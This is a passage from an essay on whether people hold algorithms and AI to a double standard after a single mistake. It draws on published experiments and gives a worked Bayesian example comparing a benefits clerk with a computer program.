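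In the second study, 684 people read about an assistant named Ezal and rated "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general":

| Expected immorality of | After the ordinary act | After the bad act |
|---|---|---|
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, because one AI's act counted against all AIs while one person's act hardly counted against humanity. But people still expected less immorality from AIs than from humans, even after reading about the bad one. They also had much less to go on. An adult has known hundreds of people and heard of many villains, so one more changes nothing, whereas someone with little experience of AI can reasonably learn something from a single case. Nor did participants single out the guilty AI for harsher treatment. In both studies, the average rating of the human culprit was worse. (The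 researchers say the opposite about their first study, but the averages they report contradict them.)

Longoni and colleagues found a similar pattern for incompetence in 13 experiments with 3,724 people. One used a real news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had been paying for 56 hours of home care a week, until an algorithm recalculated her needs and cut this to 32. Half of the participants read a version in which a person had done the calculation. All participants then rated how likely Kentucky's algorithm, or the person doing the job there, was to get such calculations wrong too. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. In another experiment, people who worked or had trained in technology made the same kind of inference. In others, reading about an algorithm's failure made people less willing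 to apply for benefits they might need.

People seem to think algorithms are all much alike, which would explain the gap between algorithm and person. When the researchers told participants that each state's algorithm came from a different contractor and had little in common with the others, the gap almost vanished (4.64 against 4.45). So participants were acting on an assumption they dropped when told it was false, rather than simply being hostile to algorithms. The gap also vanished when a person made the final decision with an algorithm's help. Participants may have been wrong to find that reassuring, since bail judges often made matters worse by overruling an algorithm.

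People may also forgive one another because they think they know how other people decide. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Young, 2022) describes experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues in which participants said they understood a human expert's decisions better than an algorithm's. When participants had to explain how such decisions work before rating their understanding, both ratings fell, but the rating for the human expert fell further.

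### What one mistake tells you

Suppose a clerk and a computer program at a benefits office each wrongly refuse an applicant who has two part-time jobs. Either the clerk has misunderstood the rule for such applicants and will get every one of them wrong, or she knows the rule and slipped. Similarly, the program may have the wrong rule built in or may have had a rare glitch.

Suppose 2 percent of clerks and 2 percent of programs have the rule wrong. Clerks who know the rule still make mistakes in 5 percent of cases, because they get tired or misread a form, while programs with the right rule make mistakes in only 0.1 percent.

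Suppose 1,000 clerks each decide one such case. Twenty have the rule wrong and make a mistake, and 49 of the other 980 slip. A wrong rule therefore causes 20 of the 69 mistakes, or 29 percent. Among 1,000 programs, 20 make a mistake because of a wrong rule and about one because of a glitch, so a wrong rule causes 95 percent of the mistakes.

| | Clerk | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake in the first case | 6.9% | 2.1% |
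| Chance that the rule is wrong, after one mistake | 29% | 95% |
| Chance of a mistake in the next such case | 33% | 95% |

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, which tells us how far to change a belief in the light of new evidence. If q is the chance that the rule is wrong and s is the chance of a slip by someone who has it right, then the chance that the rule is wrong after one mistake is

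q / (q + (1 − q)s).

The smaller s is, the more you can learn from a single mistake. The program was the better choice for applicants with two jobs until it made the mistake, and now the clerk is. A manager who takes these cases away from the program but lets the clerk carry on isn't applying a double standard, because she is judging both by how likely they are to repeat the mistake. The program may also be deciding cases in every office in the state.

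The same reasoning should make her quick to trust the program when it succeeds. If it gets one of these cases right, it must have the right rule, and she can expect it to get only one of the next thousand wrong, whereas a clerk who gets one right will still get one in 20 wrong.

But the manager would go too far if she stopped using the program altogether. If 1 percent of applicants have two jobs and the program has no other wrong rules, it makes mistakes in about 1.1 percent of all cases, compared with 5 percent for a clerk who knows every rule. The manager should send the applicants with two jobs to a clerk and leave the rest to the program. The parents who lost trust in a mostly accurate chatbot after one strange answer wrongly judged the whole system by one case.

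It would also be a mistake to blame every other program. If Kentucky's program shares nothing with this one, the chance that it has the rule wrong is still 2 percent. If there is an even chance that Kentucky bought the same program, the chance that its program has the rule wrong is about 49 percent. So the people who read about Tammy Dobbs were right to think that one state's failure could be evidence about another's, but the strength of that evidence depends on who supplied the software, which most of them didn't know.

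The argument also doesn't show that people were right to give up on the business school model. The model's predictions were within five percentiles of the correct answer only about 18 percent of the time, but people's own predictions were that close only about 14 percent of the time. Nobody can predict a student's career precisely, so even a good model will usually miss. If a sound model misses 82 percent of the time, one miss raises the chance that something is wrong with the model from 2 percent to just 2.4 percent. Seeing its mistakes gave people a reason to expect less of the model, but not to prefer human forecasts, which had larger errors.

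Language models fall somewhere between the program and the clerk. Their output is partly random, so a model may get a question wrong once and right the next nine times. A user can test whether a mistake was a slip by asking the same question ten times in fresh conversations, which is hard to do with a clerk.

### If the critic is biased

These experiments report averages, so a defender can't use them to prove that a particular critic has a double standard. Many participants bet on the model after seeing it make mistakes, and some people would ride in a self-driving car with a terrible safety record. The critic may not share the bias, or may have a good reason for treating people and machines differently, as the manager did.

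If a reporter who wrote about Tammy Dobbs never cared about the mistakes of human officials, that might explain why the story appeared. But Dobbs still lost 24 hours of care a week, which readers can check.

The bias matters more when readers rely on the reporter for information they can't check. If the reporter looks only for mistakes by algorithms, a long list of those mistakes is poor evidence that algorithms make more mistakes than officials do. Bias can also distort ratings of quality, so it was important that the San Francisco doctors who reviewed hospital summaries didn't know which ones a language model had written.

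Critics may also be biased in the machine's favour. If Bigman and colleagues are right that people are less angry when a hiring program discriminates than when a recruiter does, those who want to treat the two alike may need to get angrier about the program.
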